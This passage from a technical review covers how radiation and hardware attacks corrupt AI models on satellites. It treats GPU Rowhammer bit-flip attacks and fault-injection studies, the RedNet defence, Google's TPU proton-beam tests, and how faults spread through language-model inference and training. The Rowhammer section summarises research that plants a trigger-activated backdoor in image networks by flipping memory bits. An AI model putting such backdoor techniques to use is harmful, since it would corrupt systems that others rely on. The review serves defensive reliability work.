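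Both attacks relied on the card's error-correcting code (ECC) being switched off. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that also works with ECC on. With ECC off, the researchers found between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four Nvidia cards, compared with 16 in the 2025 experiment. The cards' ECC is thought to correct one flip and detect two in each 16-byte block. The researchers found 387 blocks with two flips and two blocks with three, which can pass as valid data. With ECC on, the attack crashed an A6000 about once an hour and could still be used to take control of the card.

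On many small computers, including Nvidia's Jetson boards, the main processor and graphics processor share the same DRAM, so a program on one can disturb a model running on the other. Wang, Roy and Fei (2026) demonstrated this in *BridgeHammer* on an Intel desktop chip. They planted a backdoor in three networks, each with 8-bit and 32-bit weights. On average, the altered networks gave the attacker's chosen answer for 88.9% of images containing the trigger and classified 86.3% of ordinary images correctly.

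Such results depend heavily on the individual memory chip. *ROBBIN* (2026) notes that hammering also flips bits the attacker did not choose, and that published success rates often come from one favourable run on one device. Wang, Roy and Fei dealt with this by mapping the chip's weak cells in advance and designing the backdoor around them. That would be difficult on a computer already in orbit, unless the attacker's own program could run there long enough to map the cells.

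All these Rowhammer attacks require the attacker to run a program on the same machine as the model, and the backdoor attack also requires pausing the model's program at precise moments. On a satellite, an attacker could run such a program from a hosted payload or an experimenter's account. Rowhammer is useful to an attacker who can't already overwrite the model file, because it crosses the isolation between one customer's software and another's.

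The GPU attacks used workstation and cloud cards, and there appears to be no published Rowhammer attack on a satellite's computer. Space hardware could be either more or less vulnerable than those cards. Lin and colleagues note that the number of reads needed to flip a bit varies with the memory technology, the individual chip and the temperature, all of which may differ in orbit.

### Faults that weight-flip tests miss

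Editing weights simulates a particle strike on memory, but particles also hit the chip's arithmetic and control circuits. Greco and colleagues warn that software bit flips are less realistic for these faults. A fault in the control circuits can stop the chip, which editing weights cannot reproduce.

Simulating faults in the circuits themselves comes closer to real hardware behavior. *Safe-NEureka* (2026), which presents an accelerator for satellites, reports 100,000 simulated faults in each test scenario, covering both the circuits that hold values and the logic between them. Some faults produced wrong results, and others caused hangs that only a reset could clear. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) addresses another gap by covering the small storage elements inside an 8-bit accelerator that briefly hold values during a calculation. Circuit simulations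 are slow, so *Safe-NEureka* had to use smaller network layers for them.

These results don't give a failure rate, because that also depends on how often bits flip. If 1% of flips ruin the output, the satellite's risk depends on whether a flip happens daily or once a year. *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026) connects the frequency of flips to their effects by measuring how often a neutron beam flipped bits in a chip running a small network, then injecting faults in software at that rate. A satellite team would also need to adjust for the particles in its orbit, where neutrons are not the main hazard.

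Lange and colleagues reset the network after each trial, but a satellite that rarely reloads its model will accumulate flips, and flips that are harmless individually may be harmful in combination. A single particle can also flip several neighbouring bits at once, which one-bit tests don't cover.

The results apply only to the tested version of the model. Wang, Deng and colleagues point out that compressing or adapting a model can change how sensitive it is to faults, so engineers need to repeat the tests after an update. They add that for a model that steers a spacecraft, engineers should trace each error through to the spacecraft's movements and check whether the system catches it before the thrusters fire.

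## Clustered bit flips and the RedNet design

In *A Case for Application-Aware Space Radiation Tolerance in Orbital Computing*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tested how accumulated and clustered bit flips affect neural networks. They used a ground copy of the AI computer aboard Chaohu-1, a radar satellite launched in 2022. They also designed RedNet, a set of changes to a neural network that helps it keep working when some of its bits are wrong.

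### About 150 flips a day

Their estimate of how often flips occur comes from Jason-2, an ocean-monitoring satellite that carried several memory chips at an altitude of 1,336 km to record radiation errors. Over three years, the rate was about 4.76 × 10⁻⁷ flips per bit per day. A program that occupies 40 MB, or 320 million bits, would at that rate suffer

$$(3.2 \times 10^{8}) \times (4.76 \times 10^{-7}) \approx 152$$

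flips a day, or one every nine or ten minutes. CloudScout, at 2.1 MB, would suffer about eight. The flips would not arrive evenly, because many of them happen over the South Atlantic Anomaly.

This rate applies only to those chips in that orbit. In general, the expected number of flips is

$$N = \sigma M \varphi t$$

where *M* is the number of bits, *t* is the time, and *φ* is the flux, the number of particles that cross each square centimetre per second. The chip's cross-section, *σ*, measures how easily a particle flips one of its bits. Jason-2's rate gives only the product of *σ* and *φ*. Another chip has a different *σ*, which also depends on the type and energy of the particles, and another orbit has a different *φ*. The Anomaly, for example, covers a smaller area at 657 km than at 1,336 km.

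Wang and colleagues also cite a general range of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ single flips per bit per day, which would mean 32 to 320 flips a day in 40 MB. Flips are far rarer on the ground. In *Emulating the Effects of Radiation-Induced Soft-Errors*, Matana Luza, Ruospo and colleagues (2021) measured the cross-section of a commercial memory chip in a neutron beam. At sea level in New York, 40 MB of that memory would suffer a single flip less than once in 900 years.

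### From memory cells to a running model

A particle hits cells on a chip, but neighbouring cells don't always hold neighbouring data. Memory systems often spread consecutive data across different parts of the chip. In one case recorded in flight, a single particle flipped the lowest bit of two bytes whose addresses were 512 apart. For a realistic test, testers therefore have to work out which parts of the model sit next to each other in the hardware.

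Wang and colleagues wrote an emulator that does this in four steps:

1. It marks the area of memory that holds the loaded model.
2. It uses the Linux kernel's records to find the physical address of each 4-kilobyte page in that area.
3. It converts those addresses into rows and columns of memory cells, picks a cell at random and, for a cluster, picks its neighbours too.
4. It converts the chosen cells back into the program's own addresses and flips the bits there.

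Clusters range from two to eight bits. At most 12% of strikes flip two bits, 2% flip three and 1% flip more. One set of 200 flips consisted of 142 single flips, 16 pairs, four triples, a cluster of six and a cluster of eight. The 22 clusters made up 13% of the strikes but 29% of the flipped bits.

The cluster patterns are the weakest part of the emulator. They come from a ground test in which neutrons hit a programmable chip with static memory (SRAM), but the Chaohu-1 computer uses DRAM, and neutrons are not the main hazard in orbit. Some manufacturers keep their memory layouts secret, so the researchers tried three plausible ones. Users can change all of these settings, and a team with test data for its own chip could use that data instead.

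### One hundred flips, placed three ways

The main comparison used ResNet-50, a standard network, trained to sort satellite pictures into 45 types of scene, such as harbour or forest. Without faults, the network was 92.0% accurate. The researchers ran each test 1,000 times, flipping 100 bits each time.

| Placement of the 100 flips | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Emulator, single flips and clusters | 47.8% to 96.1% |
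| Emulator, single flips only | 31.3% to 56.2% |
| Random, without the hardware model | 0.9% to 1.4% |

The drops in accuracy must be relative to the starting accuracy, since a network with 92.0% accuracy cannot lose 96.1 percentage points. A relative drop of 96.1% would leave it with 3.6% accuracy.

The first two rows also can't describe typical damage to the whole model. In a separate test, the researchers scattered 500 flips across the whole model, and this network's accuracy fell by at least 10% in somewhat more than 10% of runs. If 100 flips always removed nearly half its accuracy, the drop would have reached 10% in every run. The ranges look more like the results from the most sensitive part of memory, where 100 flips cut average accuracy to 53.3% and accuracy in the worst run to 3.4%.

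The large gap between the last two rows probably comes from which parts of the model the flips can hit. Earlier studies mostly damaged a model's stored weights. The emulator damages the package that the computer loads and runs, which contains both the weights and a description of how the layers connect. The weights in this package are 8-bit integers, so a flip can change one only by a limited amount, but a flip in a layer's step size or in the description of the network could do much more damage. Wang and colleagues did not test these parts separately.

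Clusters add to the damage because the sensitive bits lie close together, so a cluster that lands among them flips several bits in the same layer. Clusters also miss the sensitive area more often, so the average number of sensitive bits hit stays the same. Clusters can therefore do more damage on average only if several flips in one place do more damage together than the total they would do separately.

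Other results in the study suggest that bit flips do more damage together than they would independently. With five flips in the sensitive area, ResNet-50 failed in 4.7% of runs. If each flip had acted independently, 50 flips would have caused failure in about 38% of runs, but 76.1% failed. This also makes it risky to leave a model in memory for days. At Jason-2's bit-flip rate, a 40 MB model would collect 100 flips in about 16 hours.

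### LogClip and early exits

RedNet has two defences. The first replaces the ReLU function, which has no upper limit and so lets a huge positive value caused by a fault pass to every later layer. The replacement, LogClip, is

$$\mathrm{LogClip}(x) = \log(1 + x) \ \text{ when } 0 < x \le \theta, \quad \text{and } 0 \text{ for every other } x$$

After training, engineers run some of the training images through the network and set *θ* for each layer from the largest value they see. (In earlier sections *θ* stood for a model's weights.)

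For example, if *θ* is 20 and the correct value is 6, LogClip outputs log 7, or about 1.95. If a fault turns the 6 into 6,000, ReLU passes on 6,000, but LogClip outputs zero, and the network can often do without that one value. If a fault turns the 6 into 15, which is still within the limit, LogClip outputs 2.77, reducing the error from 9 to about 0.8.

The second defence lets the network stop early. RedNet attaches a small classifier to each hidden layer. If one classifies an image with enough confidence, the network returns that classifier's answer and skips the remaining layers, so damage in those layers cannot affect the result.

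An object-detection network can find several objects at once, so RedNet averages the confidence scores of the objects found. Each object's score is the probability that an object is present multiplied by the probability that its label is correct. For example, two objects with scores of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 have an average of 0.51, which is enough to stop if the threshold is 0.3.

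Both defences require new training. For the scene classifiers, the researchers trained the network with LogClip for up to 100 passes through the data, then trained the added classifiers for another 200. This took 32 hours of GPU time, and training the object detector took 40. To protect a model already in orbit, an operator must also upload the new version. Uploading the 20 MB object detector over Chaohu-1's radio link would take two or three orbits.

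### Accuracy, speed and cost

When the flips were scattered over the whole model, RedNet had no failed runs, even with 500 flips. Without RedNet, two DenseNet-161 networks failed in more than 20% of runs, and the object detector failed in 4.8%. The detector's worst accuracy score was 60.6% without RedNet and 72.6% with it.

Concentrating 100 flips in the most sensitive memory was a harder test. These are the results with the simplest memory layout:

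| Network | Failed runs, ordinary | Failed runs, RedNet | Average accuracy, ordinary | Average accuracy, RedNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 45 scene types | 96.1% | 0% | 53.3% | 92.2% |
| DenseNet-161, 45 scene types | 50.3% | 0.4% | 77.4% | 94.3% |
| ResNet-50, 30 scene types | 97.5% | 13.5% | 46.4% | 88.9% |
| DenseNet-161, 30 scene types | 67.7% | 0.7% | 66.2% | 89.9% |

According to the study's abstract, RedNet reduces the influence of radiation errors to about zero. That is too strong for the third network, whose RedNet version failed in 18.8% of runs with a different memory layout.

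The new training also changed the networks' baseline accuracy. The ordinary version of the fourth network scored only 85.2% without faults, so part of RedNet's advantage there comes from a better-trained model. The ordinary version of the third network scored 97.4% without faults, while the best RedNet run reached 95.2%. The tests compare the complete design with the alternatives, so they don't show how much each defence contributes.

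Stopping early also saves time. Wang and colleagues report speed gains of 8.4% to 33.0%, though their detailed results include no gain of exactly 33.0%. The 8.4% gain is for ResNet-50 with a strict confidence threshold of 0.99, where throughput rose from 95.8 to 103.9 megabits per second with no loss of accuracy. This matters because the satellite produces at least 100 megabits of images per second. A looser threshold of 0.6 gave a gain of 29.6%, but accuracy fell from 94% to 79.4%. Wang and colleagues describe the extra memory as tiny, without giving a figure in the text, and found that RedNet used less energy overall.

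These tests all took place on the ground, using an AI computer identical to the one on Chaohu-1. A laptop simulated the satellite's main computer, a bench supply provided the power, and software flipped the bits. Both sets of scene images came from Google Earth, so the tests are weak evidence of how the networks would do on the satellite's own radar images.

The RedNet paper did not compare RedNet with reloading the model on a schedule. At Jason-2's rate, reloading a 40 MB model every hour would leave it with six or seven flips on average. The ordinary network tolerated five flips fairly well, even in its sensitive area. Reloading needs a clean copy of the model and some time, but no new training.

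### Faults that get past RedNet

LogClip only removes values above the layer's limit. A wrong value below the limit passes through, somewhat reduced, and a fault that makes a value negative produces zero, as with ReLU. The limits and confidence thresholds are also stored in memory, so bit flips can corrupt them. A flip that made *θ* very small would zero a whole layer's output, and one that made it very large would remove the protection.

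Early exits can't help if the damage is in a layer before the first exit, because every answer then depends on that layer. A fault can also make the small classifier at an exit confident in a wrong answer, so that the network stops early and returns it.

Some memory faults are much larger than eight bits. Matana Luza and colleagues stored the weights of a small digit-reading network in a DRAM chip and exposed the chip to neutrons. Besides single flips and bits that stuck at one value, they found block errors that affected up to 2,048 addresses at once. A brief malfunction in a circuit shared by those addresses probably caused the block errors. Ordinary error-correcting code (ECC) cannot repair block errors because they damage more than one bit in each stored word.

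They then replayed the recorded block errors in software. One error set so many bits to 1 that every weight in a layer became negative. ReLU turned the results into zeros, as LogClip would, and the network gave the same answer for every image.

RedNet also does not alert the operator to bit flips. They can build up unnoticed while the network still gives good answers, and if the protection fails, a wrong answer looks like any other answer. RedNet does not protect against a damaged camera, a frozen processor or a latch-up. Wang and colleagues did not test it against an attacker who chooses which bits to flip. Such attackers can already ruin 8-bit networks with a handful of flips that each change a weight only moderately, so a limit on extreme values may not stop them.

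### Which layers are most sensitive?

If the same layers were always the most sensitive, engineers could protect those and leave the rest. Three studies give different answers:

- Wang and colleagues found that the sensitive bits were mostly in the first few layers, with some in the middle.
- Lange and colleagues found that exponent flips in their cloud detector did the most harm in the first and last layers.
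- Haser and Förstner (2022), in *Reliability of Neural Networks in Space*, found damage in later parts more harmful than in early ones, according to the account that Lange and colleagues give.

Differences between the networks may be part of the reason. The cloud detector labels every pixel, and its last layers work at full resolution, so an error there can directly change many labels. It also sends the output of early layers straight to late ones, so an early error can reach the final result through fewer layers. Wang and colleagues mapped the sensitive bits of classifiers, which assign one label to a whole image, and found that the pattern differed even between ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161.

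There is better evidence for the number format. In the same cloud detector, sign flips did harm only in the first layers, so the kind of bit flipped was enough to change which layers were sensitive. A sign flip changes a weight by twice its size, which is closer to the limited effect of a flip in an 8-bit weight than to the enormous change an exponent flip can cause. This may explain why the 8-bit networks also had sensitive early layers and no sensitive last layers. A huge value in the last layer is dangerous because no later layer can suppress it, and 8-bit weights rarely produce one.

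Matana Luza and colleagues compared formats more directly by running the same digit-reading network with three kinds of weights. Seven of the 17 block errors that fell within the 32-bit version's memory made it get every later image wrong, compared with four of 11 for 16-bit integers and one of 15 for 8-bit integers. These results show that the format greatly affects the overall damage, but they do not settle which layers matter most.

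The studies also used different fault models. Lange and colleagues flipped one bit per trial and tested every layer equally often. Wang and colleagues tested every bit of the loaded model in turn, so a large layer could contribute many sensitive bits even if each did modest harm. Haser and Förstner tested up to 700 flips in a network for handwritten digits, which may reveal a different weakness than a single flip does.

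Number format therefore explains part of the disagreement between the first two studies, but not the sensitive middle layers or Haser and Förstner's result. A fair test would apply the same bit flips to one network stored in two formats. Until someone does that, engineers should measure the sensitivity of the exact model they plan to fly.

### Range limits and selective hardening

RedNet changes the activation function in every layer. Wang, Deng and colleagues cite it as an example of protecting a network according to the sensitivity of its layers, but that description fits only loosely. Other researchers have tried both limiting values throughout a network and protecting only its most sensitive parts.

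In *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, Ma and Bloom (2026) argue that limits on internal values suit classifiers but not networks that output continuous numbers, such as a docking camera's distance estimates. A classifier can lose some precision and still choose the right label, but a distance estimate depends on the size of the internal values. RedNet's object detector is a partial counterexample, since it outputs the positions of objects and still did well.

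They repair the weights instead. They train the network so that each row of weights nearly follows a combination of 32 smooth patterns. Before using a row, the software looks for weights that depart sharply from the pattern and replaces each with a value calculated from the others. For example, in a row that runs 10, 12, 14, 16, a fault that turned the 14 into 78 would stand out, and the software could use the neighbouring weights to calculate a value close to the original.

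In simulations on six tasks, the repair roughly doubled how long a network could run between reloads before its error rose by 5%. ECC that corrects one flip per word extended that time by a factor of 1.62. When the allowed rise in error was 50%, the repair still roughly doubled the time, but ECC extended it by only 7%, because clusters often put more than one flip in a word. Ma and Bloom assumed that a third of strikes flip several bits, which is more than twice the share in the RedNet study, and this assumption favours their method. They also assumed that no flips occur in the step sizes. The repair misses smaller errors because it ignores any weight that differs from the pattern by less than about 42% of the largest weight in its row.

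Selective hardening aims to protect only the bits that matter most. *Reliable edge machine learning hardware for scientific applications* (2024) describes a chip for a particle-physics experiment with about 1,000 times the radiation of outer space. Keeping three copies of every weight adds 200% to the hardware needed to store them, so the researchers measured how much each bit mattered. Every bit mattered in their smallest network, so selective hardening would have saved no hardware there. The compact models that suit small satellites may therefore benefit least from this approach.

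Engineers also cannot rely on protecting only the highest bits. Ma and Bloom describe earlier work on compact integer networks in which flipping a higher bit often did less damage than flipping a lower one, because later layers masked the larger change.

Sentieys, Rech and Tommasi try to avoid extra copies altogether by changing the network's design and training. *Bit-Flip Sensitivity and Selective FP32 Protection for Onboard Neural Networks* proposes a more conventional method within NASA's Core Flight System, software that normally responds to memory corruption by restarting the affected program. A restart interrupts the program's work and discards its current state. This method instead uses an error-correcting code to repair selected 32-bit weights in memory while the program keeps running.

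## Radiation and data-centre chips in orbit

Chaohu-1's computer runs networks of a few tens of megabytes. Google and the start-up Starcloud have put data-centre chips into orbit to run language models, whose weights can take up gigabytes. Google has published radiation tests of its chip but has had a satellite in orbit only since October 2026. Starcloud launched an Nvidia chip nearly a year earlier but has published almost no measurements.

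### Google's proton tests

Project Suncatcher is Google's plan for solar-powered satellites that fly in close formation and share computing work. The satellites would carry tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's machine-learning chips. In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) report exposing a Trillium TPU and its host server to a beam of 67 MeV (million electronvolt) protons at the University of California, Davis.

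The beam was 8 cm wide, enough to cover the processor and its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of DRAM packaged with it. It delivered between about 2 and 1,000 rad a minute. The team expects 150 rad a year in orbit behind shielding equivalent to 10 mm of aluminium, so even the lowest dose rate in the test was about 7,000 times as high. That much shielding is heavy, since 10 mm of aluminium weighs 27 kg per square metre.

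The chips ran three kinds of software during the tests. Memory tests wrote patterns to the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and read them back. Other programs worked the arithmetic units hard but used little HBM. The third kind ran a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, from start to finish.

The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) showed signs of damage first, at 2,000 rad, which is 2.7 times the 750 rad expected over a five-year mission. All the other tests still ran correctly at 15,000 rad, the highest dose any chip received and 20 times the mission dose. No chip failed permanently from the accumulated dose.

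Sudden errors from single particles are more of a concern. Dividing 750 rad by the average dose per event gives the number to expect in five years:

| Event | Average dose per event | Expected in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Silent error in a transformer workload | 17 rad | 44 |
| HBM error that ECC detects but cannot correct | 44 rad | 17 |
| Crash caused by the host's memory | 400 rad | 1.9 |
| Crash caused by the host's processor | 450 rad | 1.7 |
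| Crash of the TPU itself | 5,000 rad | 0.15 |

The silent errors are the most frequent, at about nine a year for each chip, or one every six weeks. They came mainly from the processor's logic and its small on-chip memory. The team saw wrong data even when the HBM's ECC had reported no error. ECC protects numbers stored in memory, so a fault in the arithmetic can produce a wrong number that ECC then preserves.

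One rad in this beam corresponds to about 7.9 million protons per square centimetre, so the whole chip's cross-section for silent errors, which engineers can use to estimate the rate in other orbits, is

$$\sigma \approx \frac{1}{17 \times 7.9 \times 10^{6}} \approx 7.4 \times 10^{-9}\ \text{cm}^2$$

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues convert the silent-error rate to about one failure per 3 million inferences, assuming one inference per second, and consider this likely to be acceptable. If a chip spent a minute on each long answer, errors would affect about one answer in 60,000. Some of those answers would still read the same, because a small numerical error often doesn't change which words the model chooses.

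### What a proton beam leaves out

A proton beam is a fair test of two effects of radiation in low orbit, because protons make up much of the radiation that reaches a shielded chip there. The beam builds up charge in the chip's insulating layers, as years in orbit would. Its protons also sometimes hit an atomic nucleus in the chip, and the fragments can flip bits.

The energy that reached the silicon is less certain. The main heatsink would have blocked the beam, so the team aimed it from below, through about 1 mm of aluminium, a smaller heatsink and the circuit board. Most of the protons got through, but with lower and more varied energies, and they produced neutrons and gamma rays on the way. Radiation in space also has a range of energies, but the mix is different.

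The biggest omission is heavy ions. Galactic cosmic rays include nuclei as heavy as iron, which leave a much denser trail of charge than protons do and may cause a latch-up or a large cluster of flips where protons would not. They add little to the dose, so multiplying errors per rad by rads per year could underestimate their effect. Heavy-ion tests of AI chips are possible. *NASA Testing Confirms EdgeCortix SAKURA-II Radiation Resilience* (Cox, 2026) relays a company's announcement that NASA had tested its AI chip with heavy ions in Texas. The article gives no error rates, and results for that chip would not carry over to a TPU.

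A beam also delivers the five-year dose much faster than orbit does, in about six hours at 2 rad a minute and in 45 seconds at the highest setting. Two particles can then flip bits in the same word of memory before the first flip is repaired, so the test may overstate the number of uncorrectable errors. The test also leaves out five years of heating and cooling, which may weaken the hardware in other ways.

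### The Suncatcher prototype

Google launched its first Project Suncatcher prototype, built with the satellite company Planet, on 1 October 2026, as Beals (2026) announced in *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*. The journal *Joule* had by then published the peer-reviewed research behind it, according to Semana's *La apuesta de Google por llevar la inteligencia artificial al espacio* (2026).

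At the end of the month, Google's open model Gemma 4 answered a prompt from the ground with a haiku. In *We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*, Beals (2026) calls the haiku the first AI response from a data-centre-class TPU in orbit. In early November, the heat and radiation tests were still to come, according to Mediasat's *Google gets its first AI response from orbit* (2026).

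The prototype may provide little evidence about silent errors. The Vanguard USA's *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 on a TPU in orbit* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that the satellite carries four TPUs but can power only one at a time, for about 20 minutes. Even if a TPU ran for 20 minutes on every orbit, or about a fifth of the time, the beam results predict only about two silent errors a year. The flight could reveal an unexpected problem, such as latch-up or a far higher error rate, but confirming the predicted rate would take years.

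Corrected bit flips in the HBM should be more common and might give an earlier indication. But in the beam tests, the memory's firmware reported single-bit corrections only above a threshold that the team could not change. If the prototype's memory works the same way, Google will not see most of these corrections.

### What Starcloud has published

Starcloud-1, a 60 kg satellite, launched in November 2025 with five Nvidia GPUs. One was an H100, a chip that data centres use to train and run large models. The mission's main objective was to test whether such a powerful GPU could run reliably in space, according to Data Center Frontier's *Starcloud Launches Orbital AI Data Center With NVIDIA H100 GPU*.

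Starcloud does not appear to have published error or crash counts, operating hours or a measured lifetime for the H100 on its satellite. Philip Johnston, the chief executive, said in Observer's *Starcloud CEO Philip Johnston on Putting the First A.I. Data Center* (2026) that the spacecraft was "performing better than we could have hoped for". The company also says it trained a language model on Shakespeare's works and ran Google's Gemma (Observer calls it Gemini). Starcloud is the only source for these claims and for the claim that the satellite was already processing data for Earth-observation and military customers.

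The demonstrations would be weak evidence about the effects of radiation even if every detail is right. If the H100 made silent errors as often as the TPU did in the beam, a one-day training run would have about a 98% chance of avoiding them. Starcloud-1 also flies at about 320 km, roughly half the altitude Google is considering, and there is usually less radiation at the lower altitude.

A readable answer is also weak evidence that the hardware computed correctly, since a network can work normally with many flipped bits. A better test would run the same prompt and random seed on an identical computer on the ground and compare the internal results number by number. Neither company has reported doing this, and Google's haiku has the same limitation.

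Engadget's *NVIDIA's 'Kyber Galaxy' GPUs* quotes Nvidia as promising "radiation tolerance" and "single-event upset recovery" in its next hardware for orbit, a system for SpaceX's planned data centres. The article includes no error rate or beam-test result to support this.

### How a fault acts in a language model

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes each token using its weights and the key-value cache, a store of numbers calculated from the earlier text. The effect of a fault depends largely on whether it occurs in the weights, the cache or a calculation in progress.

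As in the image networks, a flipped weight stays wrong until the computer reloads it. Without ECC, a model with 4 billion 16-bit weights (64 billion bits) would collect about 30,000 flips a day at the rate measured on Jason-2. TPUs commonly use a 16-bit format called bfloat16, in which half the bits belong to the exponent, compared with a quarter in the cloud detector's 32-bit format. A random flip in a bfloat16 weight is therefore twice as likely to hit the exponent, where flips do the most harm.

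A flip in the cache usually affects only one conversation. The model uses the cache to decide how much attention to give each earlier token:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}, \qquad s_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j a_j v_j$$

*q* describes what is relevant to the current token, and the key $k_j$ describes what earlier token *j* contains. The formula turns their match score, $s_j$, into a share of attention, $a_j$. The value $v_j$ is the information token *j* contributes, and *d* is the length of each key.

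If 1,000 earlier tokens all have the same score, each gets 0.1% of the attention. A bit flip in one key that raises its token's score by 20 increases that token's share to more than 99.99%, leaving almost none for the rest. A flip that lowers the score by 20 reduces the token's share to almost zero, which may not matter unless the token was something like "not". A flip in a value does damage in proportion to the attention its token receives. Each of these errors occurs in one of many parallel attention calculations in one layer, so later layers may still correct or dilute it.

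The damaged cache entry stays in use until the conversation ends. It can also affect other users if it is part of text that the server caches and reuses for everyone, such as a standard set of instructions.

A fault in one calculation may not change the model's output. If the best candidate for the next token leads the second by 3 points and the fault moves the scores by 1, the model still picks the same token. But if the fault changes the token, the model generates the rest of the text from input that includes the wrong token. The fault can also put slightly wrong keys and values into the cache while the visible text stays correct.

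*AI Infrastructure in Space* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a model that handles images and text ran on a satellite, recovering its state after thermal interruptions became a major problem. Saving the model's cache and reloading it is one solution, but this also restores any silent errors in the cache. Recalculating the cache from the text takes more time and energy but clears those errors, though it doesn't correct any wrong words the model has already written.

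### Why training is more fragile

During inference, a fault in one chip usually spoils work on that chip. Large-scale training connects the chips, because each calculates an adjustment from its own share of the data and they all apply the average:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i$$

*N* is the number of chips and $g_i$ is the gradient that chip *i* calculates. As before, *θ* is the model's weights and *η* the learning rate. With 1,000 chips, an error of 1 in one chip's gradient changes the average by only 0.001. An error of 10³⁰ changes it by 10²⁷, and every chip uses that average to update its weights.

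All the copies then contain the same mistake, so comparing them shows no difference. A flip in one chip's weights after the update is easier to find because that copy no longer matches the others.

The training method can prolong the damage. A common one, Adam, keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of the gradient squared:

$$m \leftarrow 0.9\,m + 0.1\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow 0.999\,v + 0.001\,g^2, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}$$

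If gradients for one weight are usually around 1 and a fault turns one of them into a million, *m* jumps to about 100,000 and *v* to about a billion. The next change to the weight is only about three times the normal size. But *v* takes about 20,000 steps to fall back to 1, and the weight hardly moves for most of that time.

Engineers can reduce this risk by clipping, which scales down any gradient whose total size is above a limit. In the example, clipping would shrink the healthy entries along with the faulty one, so the fault would waste one training step instead of freezing a weight. Clipping has no effect on errors too small to push the gradient over the limit.

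### Whether ECC and restarts are enough

*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) rules out radiation-hardened chips as too slow and expensive for large-scale AI. It concludes that operators can manage single-particle errors with error-correcting code (ECC) or by detecting errors and recovering from them. Its radiation evidence is Google's beam test, which it presents more favourably than the results support. It describes the memory results as equally encouraging, although the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) degraded first, and it presents 150 rad a year as a test observation, although Google calculated that figure for the orbit.

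For independent inference jobs, the beam results mostly support this view. A fleet of 100,000 TPUs, each completing one inference a second, would make a silent error about every 36 seconds, but the share of wrong answers would be the same as for a single chip. A language model's ordinary mistakes are far more common than one in 3 million. The beam results support this view less strongly when one answer feeds into a long chain of further work or controls a spacecraft.

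Training is different because one error anywhere can affect the entire job. Multiplying the beam rates by the number of chips gives these average times between errors:

| TPUs in one training job | Between silent errors | Between uncorrectable HBM errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 days | 107 days |
| 100 | 10 hours | 26 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 hour | 2.6 hours |
| 10,000 | 6 minutes | 15 minutes |

Even the errors that ECC detects become expensive, because the whole job has to go back to its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and training state. Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely means repeating more work after a failure. If a save takes *c* minutes and failures are *M* minutes apart on average, a standard estimate of the best interval is

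$$\tau = \sqrt{2cM}$$

If each save takes one minute, a job on 1,000 TPUs should save about every 18 minutes and would lose roughly 11% of its time to saving and repeating work. A job on 10,000 TPUs should save every five to six minutes and would lose about 36%, excluding restart time. Better memory protection or spare copies of the job's state could reduce these losses considerably.

Silent errors are harder to deal with because nothing triggers the restart. By the time someone notices that training has gone wrong, every recent checkpoint may contain the damage. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say that the effect on training and the value of system-level defences need further study.

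The case for worrying about fleets relies on estimates that extrapolate from one set of ground tests to thousands of chips that nobody has flown. The estimates also treat every silent error alike, though many would be too small to affect training. Better evidence would come from injecting faults at the measured rate into a real training job and comparing the finished model with one trained without injected faults.

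Silent errors also have causes other than radiation, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues note that they occur on Earth too. A restart clears a flipped bit but cannot fix a worn or badly made circuit that keeps giving the same wrong result. Technicians in a data centre replace failed TPUs by hand, but a satellite operator has to work out which chip is at fault and can then only switch it off and use a spare.

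Repeating 1% of the calculations on a second chip would eventually expose a chip that is often wrong, but would miss about 99% of one-off errors caused by particle strikes. Checksums inside the matrix calculations could check more of the work with less computation than running everything twice.

How much this matters depends on what each company plans to run. Starcloud expects to run inference on individual satellites, according to The Vanguard USA, and SpaceX's satellites would fly too far apart to share processing effectively. Google's design is the most exposed to errors that spread, because it links satellites closely enough to work as a single computer. Its example cluster has 81 satellites within a kilometre of the centre. If each satellite carried four TPUs, as the prototype does, and all the TPUs ran at once, the cluster would average one silent error every three hours.

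Those errors would come in bursts, because the whole cluster would enter the South Atlantic Anomaly within a fraction of a second and a solar storm would hit every satellite at the same time. Operators could save a checkpoint before each crossing, then pause the training or repeat more of the calculations until the cluster left the anomaly.

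## Heat, power and overload attacks on orbital computers

Heat can slow or stop a satellite's whole computer, whereas radiation usually flips bits in one part of a chip at a time. An attacker may be able to add to the heat and drain the battery by giving a model inputs that take unusually long to process. Heat and power limits are tight on satellites like SpaceX's planned AI1, each of which would use about as much power as a full rack of data-centre chips.

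### The AI1 design

AI1 is the first satellite design for Starmind, SpaceX's planned constellation of up to a million orbital data centres. The US communications regulator, the FCC, approved the constellation on 25 November 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026). No AI1 has flown, but Wall (2026), in *The heart of Starmind*, expects the first to launch in 2027 with 72 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs on board.

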